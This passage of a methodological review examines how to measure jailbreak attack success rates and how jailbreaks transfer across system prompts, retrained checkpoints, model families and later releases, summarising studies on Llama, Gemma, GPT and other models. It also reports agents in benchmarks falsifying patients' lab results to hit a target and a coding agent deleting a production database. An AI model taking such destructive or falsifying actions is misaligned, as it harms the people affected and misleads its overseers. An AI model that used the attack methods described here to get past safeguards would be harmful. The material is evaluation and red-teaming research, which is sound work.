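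Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so grouping doesn't always matter much. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements these methods, also treats repeated responses to one item as a cluster.

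Near-duplicates can distort the success rate as well as its standard error. Suppose 60 of 100 prompts are rewordings of one request that succeeds 80% of the time, and the other 40 are separate requests that succeed 10% of the time. The plain average is 52%, but the average over the 41 distinct requests is about 12%. With one response per prompt, the clustered standard error of the 52% would be about 17 points, compared with 5 from the ordinary formula. The tester can see from the larger standard error that something is wrong, but it doesn't correct the estimate. The tester can correct it by capping the number of prompts per request or giving each request equal weight.

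How the tester should cluster results depends on the claim. If the claim is that one template works on new requests, the tester should cluster by request. If the claim is that a whole family of templates works, the tester should cluster by template, because sending 500 requests through three templates still gives a sample of only three templates.

### The same prompt in a different operational state

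Testing new prompts doesn't cover everything that changes between a test and ordinary use, because the model's operational state can change too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this state as the condition that earlier context has put a model in. The system prompt (an operator's standing instructions), the user's instructions and the conversation so far can all change it. Temperature and other sampling settings are not part of it.

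Researchers ran three attacks on seven open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. They built the jailbreak prompts with each model in its default state, then replayed them under five system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable. The temperature was 0, and a response counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it 10 out of 10. Without an attack, no request succeeded in any state.

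In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the ASR per prompt above its default level. The largest rise was on Llama 2 7B, where the ASR of LAA, an attack that uses the model's token probabilities, went from 2% in the default state to 58% with the conscientious personality. Some personalities also lowered the ASR. On Llama 3.1 8B, the agreeable personality reduced the ASR of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, from 54% to 2%.

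The count of 18 is weaker evidence than it seems, because each default state was compared with five others. If the default were no different from them, at least one would beat it by chance in about 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations, ignoring ties. In nine of the 18, the rise was at most two requests out of 50, which could easily disappear with another 50 requests. The seven rises of 10 points or more are better evidence that states matter.

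Another test used 15 role prompts that users had shared online, for roles such as tutor and data analyst. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 raised LAA's ASR, from 2% with the default prompt to between 10% and 86%. On Llama 2 13B, where the ASR with the default prompt was 14%, 11 raised it and three lowered it.

Other settings also change the size of the measured effect. At temperature 1, LAA's ASR on Llama 2 7B was already 20% in the default state, and the gaps between states were smaller. The choice of requests matters even more. On all 520 requests in AdvBench, the benchmark that supplied the original 50, the ASR still rose from 1.5% to 53.9% with the conscientious personality. On two other benchmarks, the same attack on the same model had an ASR of 0% in every state. Park and colleagues judged those responses with a refusal-phrase check, which is unlikely to explain the zeros because it wrongly counted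 53% of unsuccessful responses as successes in their validation. The 56-point rise therefore can't be generalized from AdvBench's requests to harmful requests as a whole.

A system prompt is only one of many wordings that could put a model in a given state, and other wordings may give different results. With Llama 2 13B under LAA, the original agreeable prompt gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 6%, below the default of 14%, so agreeableness seemed to protect the model. But ten rewordings of that prompt averaged 18.4%, above the default. For all five personalities, the rewordings averaged 6 to 17 percentage points higher than the original wording, although the order of the personalities stayed the same.

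Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations, just before it answered, whether the attack would succeed. A state's average classifier score correlated with its ASR at 0.94. Much of that is to be expected, because the classifier was trained on successes and failures in those same states. On the 15 role prompts, which weren't in its training data, the correlation was 0.61. The classifier might help a developer choose which states to test first, but the developer would still need to test them.

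### What to hold fixed and what to vary

As with a fixed list of candidates, the tester should keep the checkpoint, the sampling settings and the judge the same throughout. If one of these changes along with the prompts and the success rate drops, the tester can't tell which change caused the drop. The sampling settings should match those used in deployment, even if temperature 0 would be more convenient. Finding out whether a template keeps its ranking on another checkpoint requires a separate test.

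If a claim covers more than one prompt, the tester should vary the wording, and if it covers a template, the tester should vary the requests too. The system prompt can stay fixed if the claim is only about the model's default state. If the claim is about how the model behaves in operators' products, the tester should also sample system prompts, preferably real ones, with several wordings of each role.

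Sampling states adds another term to the variance, equal to the variance between states divided by the number of states. For LAA on Llama 2 7B, the ASRs in the six states have a standard deviation of about 22 points. If those six were a random sample of the states in use, the choice of states alone would give their average a standard error of about 9 points, no matter how many requests the tester sent.

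Comparisons between states are more precise than this if the tester uses the same prompts in each. The tester takes the difference for each prompt and computes the standard error, clustered if necessary, from those differences. In one of Miller's examples, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

A developer may care more about the worst state than the average one. Picking the worst of several measured states is another form of selection, so the tester should report that state's ASR on prompts that weren't used to pick it.

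## Transfer between training runs and between models

A finding that holds on new prompts still comes from one checkpoint, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often such findings hold on other models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) presented a search for a suffix, a string of characters that makes a model agree to whatever harmful request comes before it. The search needs full access to the model it attacks, but the paper reports that the suffixes showed "a notable degree of transfer" to models the search had no access to. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on an open model and use it on a commercial one.

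Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. The outcome depended on how the models had learned to refuse. Models trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse responses, were extremely hard to break even when the search ran directly on them. Models fine-tuned to imitate example responses were easy to break, and most suffixes found on them also worked on new requests from five fields.

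Here, "universal" means both that a suffix works on many requests and that it works on many models. Meade and colleagues' results support the first claim for the fine-tuned models but cast doubt on the second. However, if a model resists nearly every suffix, a failed transfer to it is weak evidence about whether it shares weaknesses with another model. A better test would compare models that are about equally easy to break and differ in one known way.

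### Training the same model again

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same jailbreaks would work if a developer retrained a model from scratch with the same data and safety training.

A model learns to predict text from a very large corpus in pretraining, then learns to answer users and refuse some requests in post-training. In each stage, a number called a seed controls the random choices. In this study, the pretraining seed set the model's initial weights and the order of the data, while the post-training seed set only the order of the training examples.

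The team started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a corpus with a particular choice of sources and filters. Each recipe had three models with 1 billion parameters, whose pretraining runs differed only in their seed. The team gave each of these 75 models the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models.

They then sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets and drew 20 responses to each prompt, more than 9 million responses in all. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labeled each response as a refusal or not. A model's score on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. For each pair of models, the team calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which shows whether the same prompts tend to jailbreak both models. The correlation does not measure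 any overall difference in how easily the two models are jailbroken.

### Removing the sampling noise

With only 20 responses per prompt, the scores are noisy, and even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To estimate the noise, the team split each model's responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and correlated the scores from the two halves. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability of the scores from all 20 responses is

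$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

For models $a$ and $b$ with an observed correlation of $r$, the corrected correlation is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

On one recipe, the models had a typical reliability of about 0.945. The observed correlation was 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing both correlations by the reliability gives about 0.98 and 0.81.

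The correction passed a check on 12 models that the team had trained twice with identical seeds, changing only how the computation was spread over the processors. The duplicates' scores had an observed correlation of 0.945, which the correction raised to 0.9999, close to the 1 expected if the scores differed only through sampling noise.

The table gives the main results. A prompt "reliably breaks" a model if at least 90% of the model's coherent responses to it are not refusals.

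| What the two models share, besides post-training | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other | Pairs in which the best template stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

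More unusual data might have a larger effect. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated highest for educational quality, and its models had an average correlation of only 0.647 with models from the other recipes. The 150 models had an average correlation of 0.636 with a version of OLMo 2 1B, a separately pretrained model whose post-training followed nearly the same procedure.

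### What carries over to a new run

Chang and colleagues took the 322 prompts that broke one model most often, a tenth of the total, and measured how often they broke another model. They chose the prompts using half of the first model's responses and calculated the prompts' success rate on that model from the other half. Without this split, the winner's curse would have inflated that success rate and made transfer look worse than it was.

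With the split, the chosen prompts broke a second model from the same pretraining run 99.4% as often as they broke the first. The figure was 93.1% for a model from a new run on the same data and 91.9% for a model trained on different data.

Much of the gap between these figures and the 60.9% of reliably breaking prompts that carried over to a new run comes from the cut-off. A prompt that succeeds 95% of the time on one model and 85% on the other counts as a failure to carry over. The team also didn't split the samples for this measure, so some prompts passed the cut-off on the first model by luck. The fair comparison is therefore with the 75.0% for models from the same pretraining run. The study's figures imply that a randomly chosen prompt would reliably break a given model only about 22% of the time, so 60.9% still reflects considerable shared weakness.

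Prompts rarely broke one model at least 90% of the time and another at most 10%. This happened for about 0.2% of prompts between two runs on the same data, and once in 240,825 comparisons between models from the same pretraining run.

Rankings of attack templates were less stable. Of the 3,212 prompts, 1,212 placed one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 templates. The template with the highest success rate on one model also ranked first on a second model in 67% of pairs when both came from the same run, but in only 27% when the second came from a new pretraining run on the same data. Each template had 5 to 24 prompts, so some of these changes at the top are between templates that were nearly tied. But when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of cases on a model from a new run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run. Even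 leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases on a new run.

The team also estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then removed both effects from the scores. The remaining scores measured how well a particular template worked with a particular request. Their correlation was 0.946 between models from the same run but only 0.421 between runs on the same data.

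Suppose a prompt breaks one model 30 percentage points more often than its template and request would predict. If this excess varies about as much from prompt to prompt in another model, the expected excess there is about 28 points if the model comes from the same training run and 13 points if it comes from a new one. A search on one checkpoint will tend to pick prompts with a large excess. New samples from that checkpoint will confirm the excess because it is real there, but most of it will be absent in a model from a new run. Chang and colleagues took their prompts from public collections, so no search had fitted them to any of these models. Prompts optimised on one checkpoint may therefore transfer less often than theirs did.

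### Repeating a run from its own seed

Reusing the original seed may not be enough to recover the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the same code, data and seed, on their own hardware. After post-training, models from these three runs had a mean correlation of 0.844 with each other. On the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

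Processors can add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding errors grow as training continues. In a separate test, runs with the same seed already had slightly different weights after the first training step. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order didn't measurably raise the correlation either. The evidence for a small gain from repeating the seed comes from one original run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

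The pattern of weaknesses was specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. From a model's scores on the jailbreak prompts, the team picked out the other model from the same run among 75 candidates every time. With 50 random prompts, they were still right 98% of the time. They correctly identified the data recipe for 24 of 50 models when the matching procedure hadn't seen the run.

### The judge, the model size and the safety data

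Models from the same run tend to write similar responses, so a judge that makes the same mistakes on similar responses could make the models look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the study's authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each response or how the judge had labelled it. Under their agreed labels, the mean correlation between models was 0.635 within the same run and 0.479 across different runs. These values are lower than the main results because they are based on three responses per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

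The difference of 0.156 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.036 to 0.294. On the same responses, the judge's verdicts gave a difference of 0.203. The judge therefore doesn't seem to have created the effect, although it may have exaggerated it. The two labellers often disagreed, and the final label matched one of them about twice as often as the other, but each labeller's original labels also showed a difference.

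The judge is a bigger problem for the absolute rates. In an audit across all 25 recipes, people confirmed only 53% of the responses that it had counted as non-refusals. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. The correction hardly changes the correlations, but it uses only one factor for each of the two prompt sources, so it can't remove errors that recur on particular prompts. The judge may be repeatedly mistaking refusals for compliance on some prompts that appear to "reliably break" a model. Even a correct non-refusal verdict doesn't show that the model's answer was useful.

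It is also unclear whether the results apply to much larger models. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern at 150 million and 300 million parameters, with a somewhat larger gap between same-run and new-run pairs than at 1 billion. But the smallest models refused so rarely that the comparison between sizes is hard to interpret, and with a different judge the gap was smallest at 150 million. The study therefore gives no trend to extrapolate to commercial models. Testing larger models would be expensive because it takes several complete pretraining runs of the same model.

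Post-training had a larger effect than the comparison of seeds suggests. In a further experiment, the team replaced the safety examples in the fine-tuning data, about 13% of the total, with the same number from other public sources. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models with the same safety data but different pretraining runs.

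Nearly all of this drop came from prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection whose training examples were part of the original safety data. The correlation was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on the 91 templates. The original data had probably taught the models to handle WildJailbreak prompts in particular ways. Chang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training. Successive releases of a product may not meet that condition.

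### What predicts transfer between different models

Angell and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak prompt's strength on one model and the similarity of two models' internal representations predict whether the prompt will work on the second model. They compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, using the 10,329 jailbreak prompts and repeated responses described earlier.

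To measure similarity, they gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal state at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers. For each model, they then paired every prompt with the 100 others whose internal states were closest. The similarity score is the number of pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. Harmless prompts keep the models' refusal behaviour from affecting the score directly.

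One study measured transfer from a source model to a target model as the chance that a prompt that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a prompt that failed on the target. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. A prompt counted as working if at least one of its ten responses scored 0.5 or more for harmfulness. Every pair of models with very similar representations had high transfer. Less similar pairs varied, and some of them also had high transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that group contains only six models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

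This measure depends only on the ranking of the prompts. A well-defended model might fail on just 1% of them and still show nearly perfect transfer, if those prompts were the strongest on the other model. The test set also mixes 33 jailbreak methods of different quality. If the same methods were generally effective on two models but each method worked on different requests for each model, the transfer score would still look good.

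Angell and colleagues then made models' representations more similar by training one model to imitate another's responses to harmless prompts, in three pairings across model families. After this training, jailbreaks for the imitating model worked better on the model it had imitated. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and attacks optimised on the imitating model, which had never seen the other model's responses to harmful requests. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent prompts in general, and not only gaps in safety training. That is plausible, but imitation also changes how a model writes and follows instructions, so the more similar representations may not explain the whole effect.

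Chang and colleagues found a related effect inside their own models. For each prompt, they replaced one internal value linked to refusal with the value from a model of another pretraining run. This moved the correlation between the two models about halfway from the usual level for different runs to the level for the same run. The result covers only one data recipe, but it suggests that much of the difference between runs lies in how strongly each model's refusal signal responds to particular prompts.

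### Thirty published attacks on ten models

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the transfer of whole attack methods, using language-model agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working code. For each of 30 attacks, they first tried to reproduce the published attack success rate under the original paper's conditions. The reproduced rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, with a typical difference of 5.7 points in either direction.

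The near-zero average slightly overstates how closely the system reproduced the published rates. When an attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, the system revised the code and kept the new version if it did no worse, but it did not revise attacks that scored too high. It revised six attacks this way. Judging by the gains that Fang and colleagues report, the average would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates without these revisions.

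Details of the code mattered much more for some attacks. For five of them, the mean attack success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the authors' code. When an attack fails on a second model, the tester should therefore check that the implementation still works on the original model.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with requests from the same benchmark and GPT-4o as the judge. Twenty attacks reached an attack success rate of at least 50% on six or more models, and 13 reached at least 70% on six or more. These results are good evidence that models from different developers and families share weaknesses.

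The threshold of six models is easier to reach than it sounds, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had an ASR of at least 50% for every attack and so always counted as one of the six. For 28 of the 30 attacks, the published result that the team reproduced was on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both of which were also among the ten models. All ten date from 2025 or earlier. Two of the newer ones, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, were much harder to break, with mean ASRs of 29.5% and 9.1% respectively.

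Averages also hid severe weaknesses. Half of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one had an ASR of 82%. Another attack reached 94% on GPT-5.1 and 100% on Qwen3-14B but never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same attack depending on which of these models they used.

### How broad attacks and unstable prompts can coexist

Chang and colleagues compare individual prompts, while Fang and colleagues compare average success rates. Two models can have the same average even if different prompts succeed on each. Suppose a template works on 60 of 100 requests on each of two models. The two sets of 60 could be identical, or they could have as few as 20 requests in common. The ASR is 60% on both models either way, but replaying the first model's 60 successful prompts on the second model would succeed 60 times if the sets were identical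 and only 20 times if they had the minimum overlap.

Chang and colleagues' result was milder. Twelve models trained on the same recipe had average non-refusal rates between 46% and 51%, yet the prompts that broke them differed noticeably from one pretraining run to another. A correlation of 0.811 is high, but averaging over requests doesn't remove the remaining disagreement. When the team ranked the 91 templates by average success rate, the rankings from two runs on the same data had a noise-corrected correlation of only 0.741. In both studies, weaknesses were partly shared. An attack's success rate can stay above 50% on most models while its place in the ranking changes, and Fang and colleagues counted only whether the rate passed 50%.

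Attacks that adapt to their target can work on another model even when the prompts they found earlier don't. Running PAIR on another model, for example, starts a new search, which can find different prompts that work on that model. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast in their tests of tool-using agents.

But adaptation can't explain all of the broad success in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Only six of the 30 attacks use the target's responses to revise their prompts, and another five generate several candidates and keep the best. At least nine of the 20 broadly successful attacks therefore worked without any feedback from the target. Adaptive attacks didn't always do better, either. On GPT-5.1, their mean ASR was 26.8%, compared with 50.9% for attacks that kept the best of several candidates. Each attack used its own default budget, so part of this difference may come from the number of tries.

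Selection probably explains some of the contrast too. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack if it works on several models, whereas an automated search keeps any attack that works on the one model it is run against. The success of published attacks across models is therefore a poor guide to how well a search's candidates will transfer.

### How many models to test

A claim about a way of training models, such as "this data recipe produces models that are easier to jailbreak", needs several pretraining runs. Let $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviation of the average non-refusal rate between pretraining runs and $\sigma_P$ the standard deviation between post-training seeds. With $n_B$ pretraining runs and $n_P$ post-trained copies of each, the standard error of a recipe's average is

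$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}$$

Chang and colleagues estimated $\sigma_B$ at 2.7 percentage points and $\sigma_P$ at 2.1. An estimate from a single model therefore has a standard error of about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between recipes. When the team compared two recipes using one model from each, the result contradicted the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

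Four post-trained copies of one run lower the standard error only to 2.9 points, while three separate runs with one copy each lower it to 2.0. As with repeated responses to the same prompt, extra copies of one run can't remove the error from sampling only one run.

Most outside testers can use only the checkpoints that developers release, so their findings apply to those checkpoints. To claim that an attack works on language models more widely, they need to test models from several developers and should treat closely related models as a cluster. Success on five fine-tuned versions of one base model is little more evidence for that claim than success on one model.

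## Retesting findings on later model versions

A new release usually differs from the old version in more than its training seed. The developer may have changed the safety data, the base model and the size all at once, so an old weakness may have disappeared or moved to other prompts. A tester can replay the old prompts or run a new search. Replay takes little work and gives a success rate that seems easy to compare with the old one, but it covers only the prompts already on the list. A new search takes as much work as the original and shows whether an attacker who starts again can still break the model.

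### Why replay favours the new version

Suppose the old and new versions each fail every time on 1,000 of 10,000 possible prompts, but have only 300 of these failures in common. The two versions are equally weak, and searches with the same budget would find 200 prompts that cause failures on each. But when the tester replays the 200 prompts found on the old version against the new one, only about 60 succeed. The success rate has dropped from 100% to 30%, and the developer might announce that the release fixed 70% of known jailbreaks.

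The problem is clear when the replay is reversed, because prompts found on the new version would succeed only 30% of the time on the old one, and the two versions can't each be safer than the other. The evidence of improvement is much stronger if prompts found on the new version work well on the old one but prompts found on the old version fail on the new one.

The size of the drop depends on how similar the two versions' weaknesses are. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ be the average success rates over all prompts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the prompts' rates on the two versions. If the rates vary about equally on both, prompts that average $s$ on the old version will average roughly

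$$\mu_{\text{new}}+\rho\,(s-\mu_{\text{old}})$$

on the new one. Chang and colleagues supply realistic values. When they gave their small models different safety data, $\rho$ was 0.558 and the average non-refusal rate on their main data recipe fell from 49% to 25%, although they had predicted a rise. Prompts with a rate of 90% on the original models would then average about 48% on the changed ones. Of this 42-point drop, 24 points reflect the lower average, and the other 18 come from selecting the prompts on the original models.

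Luck in sampling makes the drop even larger. The retest in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* showed that success rates can fall steeply on the same model, so a developer who had changed nothing could report a large improvement. Drawing new samples from the old version removes this part of the drop, but not the 18 points in the example, because those prompts really work better on the old version.

Benchmark designers faced an earlier form of this problem when they built test sets from questions that a particular model got wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that such a set can be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model. Replaying old prompts has the same bias, so a release built on a new base model can look safer than one fine-tuned from the old base, even if both are equally easy to break.

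### Four generations of Gemma

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) used both methods on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Mitra searched for attacks with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that sorts attacks into a grid and stores the best one it finds in each cell. The grid sorted attacks by strategy, encoding and category of harm. Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different seeds, then replayed every run's stored attacks on the other three models. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of stored attacks that the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scored as successful.

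The first version of the paper, from June 2026, counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. The revision of November 2026 counts only harmful content, which lowers all the rates:

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New search, counting non-refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| New search, counting harmful content | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

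Success rates in replay fell even more. In the first version, attacks from other generations succeeded 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. Under the revised criterion, the rates for all pairs of models lie between 1.4% and 7.9%, and on Gemma 4 they are at most 2.8%. Mitra calculates that the old criterion had overstated harmful success by a factor of 2 to 3 in new searches and 6 to 16 in replay. The factor is probably larger in replay because the search had favoured attacks that drew harmful content from the model it was run on. On another model, the same attacks often still avoided a refusal, but the response seldom contained anything harmful.

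A tester who only replayed earlier attacks would have put Gemma 3's attack success rate below 8%, while a new search reached 33.7%. The new-search rates are probably somewhat too high as predictions, because picking the attacks that scored best overstates how well they will work again (the winner's curse). But an attacker can pick the best attacks in the same way, so replay gives a poor estimate of the risk.

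The first version also reported p-values of about 0.03 for the improvement from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 and the decline from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The revision withdraws them because three runs per model can't support p-values that low. If two models were equally weak, all 20 ways of dividing their six results into two groups of three would be equally likely. The most extreme division and its mirror image account for two of the 20, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10. With four runs per model the minimum is 2 in 70, or about 0.03, and with five it is 0.008.

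The remaining finding is that Gemma 3 had a higher ASR than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every seed. Mitra now calls this a directional result, which seems right. The cause is unclear, since each generation was also larger than the last and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images. The judge is another weakness, because the revised ASR depends on its judgement of harm. On 52 stored responses, it agreed with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model about refusals 96.2% of the time, but their agreement about harm was little better than chance ($\kappa = 0.15$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

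New searches can also give very different results from each other. Under the original criterion, the three runs on Gemma 4 gave ASRs of 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7% for cybercrime. A tester who had run only one of them could have concluded that attacks in that category rarely succeed, that they succeed half the time, or that they usually succeed.

### Releases that lose robustness

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) found a similar reversal in commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports its tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, all on the same 7,826 harmful requests. AI4I tried each request with two attacks, TAP and PAP, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. In TAP, an attacker model grows and prunes a tree of prompts, using the target's responses as feedback. PAP rewrites each request once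 in persuasive terms. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

| ASR per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, at least four of five judges | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both attacks, at least one judge | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both attacks, all five judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
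| TAP, non-empty responses only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, non-empty responses only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under the four-judge rule, Fable 5's attack success rate was half that of Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1's was higher than Opus 4.8's. If one judge's vote is enough, Fable 5.1's rate was slightly lower than Opus 4.8's, though most of Fable 5's improvement was still lost. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every voting rule.

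Part of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty responses. It answered only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, while PAP still showed a clear difference. An empty response protects against the attack, but a change to a filter could remove that protection without any change to the model.

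The comparison is complicated because AI4I tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others, used a newer attacker model, and didn't rerun Fable 5 with it. The study argues that a stronger attacker should have helped TAP and PAP about equally, whereas PAP's success rose far more. This argument isn't convincing, because PAP gets one try and depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while TAP can recover from a poor prompt by searching further. The study has better evidence from requests about child safety, where TAP's ASR fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, a drop that a stronger attacker wouldn't cause. Fable 5.1 is probably weaker against persuasion, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and the study claims only the direction.

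Fable 5.1's worst subcategory was psychological manipulation, with an ASR of 45.6%. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests, with an ASR of 26.7% for phishing and ransomware, where both Fable models rarely failed. Replaying the prompts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 might well have missed Fable 5.1's weakness to psychological manipulation.

A fixed test set avoids the bias in replay if nobody chose its contents because they worked on the old version. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes one such set, ODCV-Bench, which has 40 scenarios. Each pressures an agent to meet a performance target that it can reach by breaking a rule. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial changed the laboratory results of 25 people who didn't qualify.

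The team ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same scenarios. The share of runs with a deliberate violation fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the nine changes clearly exceeded sampling noise, and both were increases: from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Average severity also clearly fell in three of the families whose rates fell. The results are good evidence that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor, but they don't show how often this happens. Rerunning the same scenarios also can't reveal failures outside them, though a new search can.

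Studies of this kind need more than two versions and more than one attempt per task. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks security flaws in the code that successive models write. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between working code and secure code widened at a middle version before it narrowed. The widening appeared only with 50 attempts per task, so a test with one attempt would have missed it, as would a comparison of only the first and newest versions. Comparing only Gemma 1 and Gemma 4 would likewise hide the rise at Gemma 3.

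### Newer attacks on older models

Researchers can also replay attacks on earlier models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections, while the models it attacked trained to resist them. The team replayed attacks from the training run on held-out GPT versions. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

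This replay is fairer than one that starts from the old version's failures if the search didn't use any of the versions being compared to select its attacks. But OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2, so later models may have learned to resist this style of attack in particular. Attacks can also be specific to their targets. In an early run against nine models, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others.

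Wallace and colleagues also ran new searches against each version from GPT-5.3 onwards. The success rate fell with every version and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. When they replayed human-written attacks from the same scenarios on GPT-5.6, none really succeeded, but the new search still found some that did. The new search is a limited test because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker that played no part in the training would be a better test.

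### How to read a failed replay

If a jailbreak that passed confirmation on the old version produces no harmful responses on the new one, the original finding may have been false. For example, the first judge may have repeatedly mislabeled a certain kind of refusal as compliance. If the tester has since switched to a better judge, the corrected labels will make it look as though the model was fixed.

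When old prompts stop working on a later model version, the developer may have repaired the weakness or may only have taught the model to recognise those prompts. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), developers may increasingly configure their systems to refuse prompts with known jailbreak characteristics, which could improve resilience at little cost. This helps against attackers who copy published jailbreaks, but replaying the old prompts gives the same result whether the repair is narrow or broad. Similarly, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that after unlearning, which tries to delete something a model has learned, a behaviour may seem to be gone but still occur when prompts are paraphrased.

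The test conditions may have changed too, for example through a new system prompt, filter or temperature. There may also have been too few trials, since some prompts that Angell and colleagues tested got both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten responses.

The fullest attempt to separate these explanations is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses public reports of AI agents causing harm to rebuild each incident offline. One report describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database. In the rebuilt incident, the project's tests use the live database, the hazard that caused the deletion according to the report. A control is identical except that its tests use a temporary database. Code then checks whether any records are gone, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

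The team made 108 of these replications and ran five current models three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The team also repeated 15 of the replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna, and none of the 600 control sessions ended in harm. The controls show that the hazard, not the task alone, caused most of the harm.

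In 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five models caused the reported harm. Software agents read the transcripts of these sessions to decide whether the model's behavior or a flaw in the replication had prevented it. In 23 cases, an older or weaker model caused the harm in the unchanged replication, so the replication worked and the current models had stopped making that mistake. Another 16 replications produced the harm after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out. The controls received the same changes.

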